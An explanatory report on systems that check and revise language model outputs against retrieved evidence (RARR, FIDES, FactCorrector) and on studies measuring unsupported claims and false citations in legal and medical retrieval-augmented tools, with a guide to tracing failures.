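The best-known system of this kind is RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built it around PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They did not train PaLM for the task but put a few worked examples in each prompt. One example is a short draft about the nasal cycle, which claims that the nose switches between nostrils, that during sleep it does so about every 45 minutes, and that this prevents a buildup of mucus. RARR handles such a draft in six steps:

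1. **Question generation.** PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the draft that needs checking. Here it asks whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. The system runs this step three times and pools the questions.
2. **Web search.** Google Search returns five pages for each question.
3. **Evidence selection.** The system takes every run of four consecutive sentences from those pages as a possible snippet. A smaller model scores how relevant each one is, and the system keeps the best snippet for each question.
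4. **Agreement check.** PaLM writes down the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then compares them. The draft implies 45 minutes, while an article citing a small 2016 study gives about two hours.
5. **Minimal edit.** If the answers disagree, PaLM names the words that need changing and rewrites the draft, leaving the rest as it was. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. It repeats steps 4 and 5 for each question, always on the latest version of the draft.
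6. **Report.** The system attaches at most five snippets as evidence.

To choose the snippets for the report, it looks for the set A that maximises

coverage(A) = Σ_i max_{e in A} relevance(q_i, e)

Each question q_i counts only its most relevant snippet e, so two snippets about the same point add little.

The nasal example also shows that a correction can be slightly wrong. The revised draft gives two hours as the interval during sleep, but the snippet gives a general average and does not mention sleep.

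### Measuring attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues scored each revision on two measures. For a revised text y and a report A,

attribution(y, A) = average of AIS(s, A) over all sentences s in y

AIS stands for "attributable to identified sources". A sentence scores 1 if human raters find that the snippets fully support it and 0 otherwise, so one unsupported detail makes the score 0.

Attribution alone is easy to game. An editor could throw the draft away and paste in any retrieved document. The document supports every one of its own sentences, so attribution would be 100%, even if the text no longer answered the question. The second measure therefore compares the revision y with the original draft x:

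preservation(x, y) = intent(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

The intent score is 1 if raters judge that the revision completely keeps the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

F1 = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

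In one of the paper's examples, the first sentence of a 131-character draft said that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th central pay commission. The second sentence dated the commission to 2014 and its report to 2016. The evidence confirmed everything except the report's date, which should have been 2015. The draft's attribution score was 50% because the evidence fully supported only one of its two sentences.

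RARR changed the 6 to a 5, so the Levenshtein distance is 1. Preservation is 1 × (1 − 1/131) = 0.992 and attribution is now 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.992 / 1.992 = 0.996. EFEC, an older editing system, cut the draft to one sentence dating the commission to 2014. That sentence also has full attribution, but it loses most of the draft's content. Raters gave it 0 for intent, so its F1 is 0.

### How much RARR improved, and how much stayed unsupported

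EFEC is a smaller model that its developers trained to correct Wikipedia-style sentences. Gao and colleagues gave it the same evidence as RARR. They also tested LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that drafts a reply, searches and then revises it. LaMDA ran its own searches, so its starting scores differ. Each test set had 150 drafts:

| Drafts | System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | F1 |
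|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 57.0 |
| | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 24.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 45.9 |
| | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 30.0 |
| Replies in a conversation | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% | 41.5 |
| | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 31.9 |
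| | LaMDA | 16.0% | 27.1% | 21.3% | 16.6 |

RARR was the only system that usually preserved the draft's intended answer. EFEC had higher attribution scores on all three datasets, largely because it compressed several sentences into one that was easier to support.

Most sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits. On average, 56.6% of sentences in the factual answers failed the test, as did 68.5% in the reasoning and 71.7% in the conversations. Some of these sentences, such as "I agree", need no source but count as failures anyway. Better editing could have fixed much of the problem, at least in the factual answers. When the researchers edited 30 of those drafts by hand until the evidence supported every sentence, they preserved 88% of the text, for an F1 of 93.6.

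The search was often the weak point. In a check of 40 drafts, the generated questions covered every aspect of the text more than 80% of the time. The search worked well for named people, films and events but poorly for general statements such as "Video games require electricity", which are so obvious that few pages state them. It also worked poorly for news summaries about little-known people, because it could return pages about somebody else with the same name. On those summaries, an automatic version of the attribution score fell slightly after revision, from 18.3% to 16.9%. A hospital or law firm with two patients or clients of the same name would probably have similar trouble.

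### Where revision goes wrong

Some of RARR's edits made correct drafts false. One draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page inviting people to watch the series on the channel MeTV. The page was accurate, but it referred to reruns shown much later, not the original broadcast. The system replaced NBC with MeTV and kept the original dates.

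The agreement check is meant to prevent such edits, and the system made more of them without it. One draft said that ocean currents had introduced the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, while a snippet described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general. With the check switched off, PaLM edited the draft to mention ballast water, although the snippet did not mention this starfish.

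RARR also does not repair reasoning that depends on a corrected fact. One question was whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, and the draft answer was that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. In a clinical note, it could similarly correct a patient's kidney function but leave a dose calculated from the old value. When PaLM answered the original questions from reasoning drafts, revision lowered its accuracy by up to 2.6 points, whichever of the three systems had revised the drafts. By contrast, RARR's revisions of factual answers raised accuracy by about five points.

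RARR usually leaves a claim in place when its search finds no evidence about it. This suits statements that need no source, but it also leaves in fabrications such as a nonexistent court case, which no page is likely to contradict. In professional use, it is safer to remove claims for which no evidence was found or mark them as unverified.

A claim can be well attributed and still be out of date. One draft included the claim that California produces the most peaches. When the researchers used that sentence as the search query, they found an article that supported it. RARR's more neutral question, about which state produces the most peaches, retrieved a newer article, according to which South Carolina had overtaken California. Either version of the claim could receive a full attribution score. The score does not depend on which article is newer or more reliable, and a claim counts as attributed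 if any one source supports it, even when others contradict it.

### Checking one claim at a time

Later systems usually split the draft into claims before they search. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* that RARR's questions are sometimes irrelevant and miss part of the answer. Their system, FIDES, first divides the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with names, because a search for "it is one of the most dangerous volcanoes" finds little. It then splits each sentence into facts, searches for each fact, edits the draft if the evidence conflicts with it, and gathers the evidence for each sentence.

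Yan and colleagues automatically measured how well the evidence supported each sentence and how much of the retrieved evidence was useful, then combined the two measures into one score. With GPT-3.5-turbo on Natural Questions, FIDES scored 0.714 and their reproduction of RARR scored 0.534. When they returned to searching with questions but kept the rest of FIDES, its score fell to 0.602.

Most of this gain came from better evidence rather than from the editing itself. On Natural Questions, the support score for the sentences rose only from 0.665 before FIDES edited them to 0.681 afterward. On another question set, it fell from 0.801 to 0.799. The paper also reports "abnormal" editing at rates from 20% for Llama 3 70B to 43.75% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It does not define the term exactly, but the rates seem to be the share of test runs in which scores fell after editing, not the share of individual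 edits that were wrong.

FIDES also searches with the draft's own statements, which led to the outdated peach article. Gao and colleagues had found that such searches make a draft look better supported even before editing, so part of FIDES's advantage may come from pages that repeat the draft's claims. Answers that combine several facts remained difficult. Under a stricter score that accepts or rejects each answer as a whole, FIDES had adequate evidence for 50% of answers on Natural Questions but only 20% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions.

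Checking whole sentences can be more accurate than splitting them into single claims. *VeriFact* (2025) compares statements in clinical text with the patient's health record. On summaries written by a language model, it agreed with clinicians' judgements 92.7% of the time when it checked whole sentences and 88.8% when it checked single claims. This may be partly because sentences hold about 2.2 times as much information as single claims, so retrieving the same number of them from the record gives the checker more context. Splitting can also create false claims, for example when a sentence lists two drugs and two conditions and the model pairs them wrongly.

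Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) try to use all the evidence together in *FactCorrector*. Their system builds a graph that links each claim to every snippet supporting or contradicting it, and snippets to one another, then calculates the probability that each claim is true. It gives a language model the claims that failed, with the relevant evidence, and asks for a new version. The researchers tested the system on explanatory answers, half of which they had a model write with deliberate errors. With Llama 3.3 70B running the system, the share of supported claims rose from 78% to 97%. RAC, which corrects each claim using only that claim's own evidence, reached 91%.

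These scores are probably too high, because the assessment program and language model that found the errors also graded the corrections. Just asking Llama to correct the answers from memory gave 95%. The questions came from a public Reddit forum, so Llama's training data may have included similar answers. On a set of biographies, correcting from memory improved results for two models but worsened them for two others.

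A human check of 30 corrected answers was much less favourable. The answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones before correction. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. In another test, the researchers gave it 100 true claims along with some evidence against them. With Llama, a separate model judged that only 60 kept their meaning. High attribution after revision therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct parts of a draft survived.

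### When the checker is wrong

Most studies assume that the checker judges every claim correctly. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested that assumption on 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 drafted each answer without documents. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini then split the answer into claims and compared each with five guideline passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, for up to three rounds. Running this process three times with each of four retrieval methods produced 1,920 final answers.

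The researchers then went through all 606 claims that the checker had rejected in the first round, and a practising internist confirmed the errors:

| What the audit found | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 |
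| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the claims the checker rejected were real errors, so counting every rejection as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number. Most real errors were small, such as a changed numerical threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly, which makes them hard to judge from a few short passages.

False alarms also cause harm because the model has to change something. The researchers traced 75 distinct correct claims that the checker had rejected, and 15 of them were wrong after rewriting. Of 59 distinct real errors, 38 were corrected without damage.

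After correction, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained at least one real error that the checker had flagged. These answers contained 49 such errors, 17 of which (35%) the correction process had introduced. The number of wrong claims therefore fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of 83%. The paper describes a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude because it compares 284 wrong claims with 32 wrong answers.

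The 1.7% also leaves out errors the checker missed. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 of 14,274 claims, or almost one for every four answers. The errors in the sample were again small. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline says 170.

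Restricting the search to the right guideline and section slightly raised the share of rejections that were real errors, from 46.8% to 50.6%. Disagreement between two models was a more useful warning. Of the claims that GPT-4.1-mini accepted, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 that it also accepted. These samples are small, but a doctor with limited time should probably check the disputed claims first.

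Masimov and colleagues withheld documents during drafting so that errors would occur naturally. A working system can both retrieve documents before drafting and check the answer afterwards, as Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) do in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*.

### Adding citations during or after writing

Some builders want to add sources to an answer without rewriting it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite as they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft, mostly using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over four datasets and all methods, human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards and 69% when the model cited as it wrote. But 37% of outputs with citations added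 afterwards, and 41% of those with citations written along the way, contained a citation that was invented or came from outside the collection.

Citing during writing did better on FEVER, where each output contains a single claim. Its best citation accuracy was 94%, against 75% for adding citations later. Using retrieval mattered more than the timing of citations. On the same dataset, retrieval raised the accuracy of citations made during writing from 27% to 77%.

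### What checking costs

Checking takes many more model calls than writing the draft. RARR makes three calls to generate questions, one agreement check for each question and one edit for each disagreement. A draft that leads to eight questions and two disagreements needs 3 + 8 + 2 = 13 calls to PaLM, plus eight web searches. The agreement checks have to run one after another because each uses the latest version of the draft.

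Researchers soon tried to do this with less computation. *PURR* (2023) replaced the large model with two much smaller trained ones, one to write the search queries and one to edit the draft using all the evidence at once. FactCorrector instead uses more computation because it compares every claim with every snippet, so an answer with 10 claims and 30 snippets needs about 300 calls per round. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a small model to make the correction in a single call. It improved the share of supported claims on their explanatory answers with all four models they tried, but always by less than the full FactCorrector system.

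Cheaper models have made price less of an obstacle. In the cardiology study, an answer with eight claims needs about ten model calls for the draft and first check, and another ten for each round of rewriting. Masimov and colleagues paid about 1.7 cents per answer, although each answer used about 33,000 input tokens on average. Running the process three times would cost about five cents at that price. This may be worthwhile, because a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, the extra runs also produce more false alarms, and a doctor's time to sort through them costs far more than the model calls.

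## Measuring the unsupported claims that remain in legal answers

A system that retrieves documents before drafting and checks the draft afterwards still leaves some errors, and anyone deciding whether to use it needs to know how many. The count depends on what the evaluator treats as an error and on whether they count answers, claims or citations. Law is the best-studied case because lawyers have to cite an authority for almost every legal statement, and anyone with access to the authority can check the statement against it.

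The measured error rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 5,140 citations that 15 models gave in answers about Colombian law. Only 1.6% referred to a provision that does not exist, but another 45.2% referred to a real provision that did not support the claim, so counting both raises the error rate to 46.8%. The best model, GPT-5.4, cited correctly 90.3% of the time, and the worst, Nemotron 49B, 23.1%.

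### The case for relying on retrieval

Retrieval should suit law particularly well. Publishers have collected and indexed statutes and judgments for decades, and a program can check that a cited case exists by looking it up. A model with the judgment in its prompt can take the court, year and outcome from the text instead of having to recall them.

*LegalCiteBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the right case from memory, without retrieval, and current models struggle. Telling them to decline when unsure reduced the number of invented cases but did not make the remaining citations more accurate. Earlier research found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries.

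The companies that sell legal research tools make the same argument. LexisNexis advertises that citations in its Lexis+ AI are real, verifiable and linked to primary sources. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". An imperfect tool can still be worth using, since lawyers who work without one also make mistakes.

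### Three commercial tools in 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* by running 202 questions through Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not select the ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

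The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. To test the grading, another evaluator independently assessed 48 answers and gave 85.4% of them the same final label.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions, incomplete answers to 18% and hallucinated answers to 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a small collection of practice guides rather than case law, left 62% of its answers incomplete. That is the only reason it hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, on slightly more than one question in six. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+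 AI.

Magesh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents, and it hallucinated more often than all three tools. But among direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate and made retrieval look more helpful than it was.

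These rates do not show how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary work, because the researchers designed many of the questions to probe known weaknesses. The rates also depend on answer length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's tool had more chances to make at least one mistake.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Many of the errors were citations of real cases that did not support the answer. The first three examples here come from Westlaw's tool and the last two from Lexis+ AI:

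| Case cited | What the answer claimed | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Robers v. United States* | Receiving the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as getting part of the money back | Held the opposite |
| *Doo v. Packwood* | A ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable | Reversed a lower court's finding that the ban was unenforceable |
| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognised players' rights to what they create in a virtual world | Described an announcement by the company being sued |
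| *People v. Lopez* | A vehicle search was lawful under an earlier case, *Arturo D.* | Overturned *Arturo D.* |
| *Byrd v. State* | A new law makes unauthorised camping on state land a crime | Struck that law down |

All five citations lead to real judgments, so a program that only checks for invented cases would accept them. A lawyer has to read each judgment to tell whether a sentence states the court's decision, one side's argument or a rule the court went on to reject.

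*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which evaluators check whether a source supports the claim and whether it is the right kind of authority, from the right date and court. *Arturo D.* would fail this test, even if its text matches the claim, because a later court overturned it.

In April 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found in *United States v. Farris* that a defence lawyer's briefs attributed quotations to genuine authorities that did not contain them. The briefs also misrepresented what two earlier cases had decided. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, the lawyer admitted that his staff had drafted them with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer AI product, and that he had filed them without properly verifying the citations. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment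 for the appeal. One case cannot establish how often such errors occur, but a newer tool connected to a legal database did not prevent them here.

### Later tests of commercial tools

The 2024 results are too old to describe the products now on sale. The legal research site LLRX points out in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* that the results do not cover CoCounsel or Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025.

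In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI ran a later comparison, *VLAIR* (2025), of three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. All four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025).

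This is the best evidence here for the argument that a tool only has to do better than a lawyer working alone. But the lawyers wrote shorter answers, so they may have lost marks for missing points. Evaluators could also give partial marks, so an average of 80% does not mean that one answer in five contained a false statement.

Access to a legal database made more difference to the citations than to the answers. ChatGPT matched the specialist products' average of 80% for accuracy but scored six points below their average for the quality of its sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions about more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions.

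Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were absent. Vals AI lets companies withdraw a product before publication, so the published average could overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

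### Counting individual claims

An answer-level rate treats an answer with one small error the same as an answer with ten serious ones. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) therefore also counted claims in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They combined two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever E5, with four language models to make eight systems. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code.

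The questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark the same team describes in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers from the two laws, and a legal expert reviewed them. Each system received ten passages of 600 tokens. RefChecker, a program running on GPT-4, then split each answer into claims and compared them with the reference answer and the passages. A claim counted as unsupported only if neither the reference answer nor any passage backed it.

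In this table, "claims" is the average number per answer, "unsupported" is the share of claims without support, and "affected" is the share of answers with at least one such claim:

| System | GDPR: claims | Unsupported | Affected | Civil code: claims | Unsupported | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
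| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |

BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest share of unsupported claims on both laws, but one in five of its GDPR answers contained at least one claim that neither the passages nor the reference answer supported.

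A supported claim may still answer the question incorrectly. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, 49.6% of claims matched the reference answer and 48.9% matched only a retrieved passage. Many of the claims in the second group are probably true and more detailed than the reference answer. But a claim taken from the wrong article of the law would also count as supported, so the 1.5% of claims counted as unsupported does not include such errors.

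The high civil-code rates for Llama and Mixtral with BM25 also need some caution, because some of the gap between the models may come from the search. The passages retrieved in those runs contained about 65% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with about 90% in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 runs. BM25 should return the same passages whichever model writes the answer, and Das and colleagues do not explain the difference.

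### The stricter count of contradicted claims

Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. By this measure, between 5.3% and 24.1% of GDPR answers and between 14.8% and 27.9% of civil-code answers contained an error. For BM25 with GPT-5, the rates were 10.7% on GDPR and 16.6% on the civil code.

The second of those figures, this system's stricter rate on the civil code, is twice its ordinary rate of 8.3%, and the researchers do not explain why. Contradicted claims should be a subset of unsupported ones, so the stricter rate should not be the higher of the two.

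Their own test of RefChecker gives good reason to distrust the stricter count. A legal expert labelled 453 claims about the GDPR and found seven contradictions. RefChecker found one of the seven, and its precision of 2.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about 37 other claims. On the civil code it found eight of 24 contradictions. It was better at recognising claims that the evidence did not mention, finding 72% of them on the GDPR and 62% on the civil code. The ordinary rates are therefore more useful than the strict ones, but they are estimates from an imperfect checker.

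### From claim rates to answer rates

A low claim-level rate can go with a fairly high answer-level rate, because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, p is 0.015 and n is 17.9, so the formula gives 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%. The observed rate was 20.1%. For BM25 with Llama on the civil code, the formula gives 1 − 0.821^6.1, or about 70%, but only 45.8% of answers contained unsupported claims. The observed rates are lower because errors cluster, with several unsupported claims in some answers and none in many others.

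Both calculations are approximate. The published claim rates average the share of unsupported claims in each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. The paper also lists how many answers had one, two or more unsupported claims. Those counts suggest a rate over all claims of about 1.9% for the GPT-5 system and 15% for the Llama system. With these rates, the formula predicts 29% and 63%, so errors seem to cluster in both systems.

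Unsupported claims often occur together in the same answer. Of the 77 civil-code answers in which the Llama system made an unsupported claim, 44 contained more than one, as did 15 of the 30 such answers from the GPT-5 system on the GDPR. A lawyer who finds one unsupported claim should therefore check the rest of that answer with extra care.

The answer-level rate can also hide differences between systems. On the GDPR, E5 with GPT-4 had the same answer-level rate as BM25 with GPT-5 (20.1%) because it made fewer than half as many claims, although those claims were unsupported twice as often. Its answers also covered only 63% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 78% for BM25 with GPT-5. Reporting only the share of affected answers will favour systems that leave out facts.

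### False premises and an expert's questions

Some users ask questions that assume something untrue. One question in the benchmark is how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A good system has to correct the user before answering.

The benchmark contains only 13 of these questions, too few to compare systems with confidence. BM25 with GPT-5 made no unsupported claims on any of them, while BM25 with Mixtral made at least one in each of its answers to the five questions about the civil code.

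A second test is more informative. Another legal expert wrote 142 new questions, half about each law, and many more of them had false premises. Das and colleagues ran six of the eight systems on these questions, leaving out the two with Mixtral. The shares of answers with at least one unsupported claim were as follows:

| System | GDPR: all questions | GDPR: false premise | Civil code: all questions | Civil code: false premise |
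|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 22.5% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 18.3% | 23.1% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 42.3% | 53.9% | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 18.3% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 38.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 54.8% |

False premises raised the rate for every system on the GDPR, but for only some of them on the civil code. By contrast, Magesh and colleagues had found that the commercial tools they tested were most accurate on false-premise questions. Their false premises may have been easier to spot. For example, they asked for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of stealing sunlight from solar panels. The two studies also used different measures. If a system correctly states that a law contains no such rule, there may be no passage to support the statement, and RefChecker will accept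 it only if the reference answer makes the same point.

GPT-5 did much worse than on the benchmark. With BM25, its rate of unsupported claims on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. Its answers were shorter than before, with about five claims each, so length cannot explain the increase. GPT-4 with E5 did best on both laws.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions from the text of the laws. Such questions tend to reuse the wording of the passage that answers them, which helps a retriever that matches words. An expert writing from experience is less likely to repeat that wording. Whatever the cause, a firm should test a system on questions from its own lawyers before relying on its benchmark score.

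GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on the stricter count, and Das and colleagues conclude that it contradicts the evidence less often. This conclusion is weak because the count depends on the part of RefChecker that missed six of seven contradictions.

### A reported fall to almost zero

*Reliability by design* (Dantart, January 2026) reports far better results. Dantart had 12 models draft Spanish legal documents for 75 tasks under each of three conditions, producing 2,700 answers. The models worked without source documents, with basic RAG, or with an advanced system that added a retriever trained on Spanish law, reranking and a check of each sentence against its sources. Three senior lawyers graded the answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them.

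Dantart's main measure is the share of citations that are false. A citation counts as false if the authority does not exist, if the court, date or number is wrong, or if the authority does not support the argument. According to the abstract, the rate was over 30% without documents and under 0.2% with the advanced system. The main results table gives 26.8% without documents, 8.3% with basic RAG and 0.046% with the advanced system.

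Dantart also lists what kinds of false citation occurred. Multiplying those shares by the overall rates gives the approximate share of all citations with each error:

| Error | Without documents | With basic RAG |
|---|---|---|
| The authority does not exist | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong court, date or number | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| A real authority does not support the point | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| The rule is no longer in force | 1.7% | 1.2% |

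If these figures are right, basic retrieval removed almost all the invented authorities but hardly any of the misused ones. A vendor who counts only invented cases could then truthfully report a 0.2% error rate for a system that gets 8.3% of its citations wrong.

Different definitions can explain why the basic RAG result seems to conflict with what Das and colleagues found. An error rate of 8.3% per citation is within their range of 1.2% to 17.9% per claim. At that rate, if errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about a 58% chance of containing at least one false citation. However, Dantart's citation rate excludes legal statements that have no citation, while Das and colleagues count every claim.

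Differences in definition cannot explain why Dantart's advanced result is so low. Even at 0.15% per citation, only about 1.5% of documents with ten citations would contain a false one, whereas the best system on the ClaimRAG-LAW benchmark had unsupported claims in 8.3% of its civil-code answers and 20.1% of its GDPR answers. Dantart's definition of a false citation is also fairly broad, so it should not produce an unusually low rate.

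The paper has several internal problems that make this result hard to trust:

- The advanced system's rates for individual models run from 0.11% to 0.19%, so their average cannot be 0.046%.
- The caption of the table with those rates mentions "simulated empirical variability", without explaining what was simulated.
- The section on limitations describes reranking and self-checking as techniques that the study did not explore, although they define the advanced system.
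- GPT-5.2's worst task with the advanced system has a false citation rate of 1.1%. With one answer per model and task in each condition, that answer would need about 90 citations.

Reranking and checking against sources may well reduce false citations, but this study is not good evidence that they bring the rate close to zero.

### What evaluations in health care leave out

Medicine has many more evaluations of RAG, but few of them measure support for individual claims. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of health-care systems published up to May 2026. They recorded which tests each study reported:

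| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by people | 94 | 59.9% |
| A separate test of the retriever | 47 | 29.9% |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 | 28.7% |
| Whether answers were faithful to the evidence | 41 | 26.1% |
| A fine-grained check of the evidence | 22 | 14.0% |
| A test in or close to clinical use | 17 | 10.8% |

The other 140 studies tested their systems only offline, for example on a fixed set of questions. Such a test cannot show whether a busy doctor would notice a wrong dose or open the cited guideline.

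The quality of the grading is often unclear too. Of the 94 studies with human evaluators, only 26 reported how well the evaluators agreed. Another 41 studies used a language model as a judge, and 15 of those described any measures against bias. The experience with RefChecker suggests that a hospital should ask about both evaluator agreement and bias measures before accepting a published error rate. It should also ask for a separate test of the retriever, because a score for the final answer alone cannot show whether the system failed to find the right document or found it and misread it.

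## Tracing an unsupported answer to its cause

To find out why a system gave a bad answer, an investigator can follow the question through the pipeline and look for the first part that failed. This requires a saved record of the search query, the retrieved passages in order, the full prompt and the version of the collection. Without that record, repeating the search may return different passages if the collection has changed since.

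| Question | Test | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the needed passage in the collection? | Find the answer by hand in a trusted source, then look for that document in the index | No wording of the query brings up the answer | Add the document, or fix its conversion to text |
| Did the search retrieve it? | Look up the passage's rank for this query | The passage is in the index but ranks below the top-k | Rewrite the query, combine retrievers, rerank or raise k |
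| Did the retrieved set suffice? | Ask a person to answer from those passages alone | The passages are on topic but lack a needed fact | Search for the missing fact, or decline to answer |
| Did the model follow the passage? | Run the question again with only that passage, then with none | The answer changes when other passages are gone, or stays the same without any | Remove distracting passages, or change the prompt or model |
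| Was the passage right and current? | Compare it with the latest official version | The answer matches its source and is still wrong | Correct or withdraw the document, and find other answers that used it |

The order matters because rewording the prompt cannot fix an answer that depends on a document nobody added. Several parts can fail at once, so the investigator should rerun the question after each repair.

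### Missing and unretrieved passages

A missing document is easy to overlook. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a semantic search always returns its top-k passages, whereas a web cache reports a miss when a page is absent. The investigator therefore has to find the answer independently and search by title or exact phrase for the document that contains it. The document may also be present but damaged, for example if a dose table lost its columns in the conversion from PDF.

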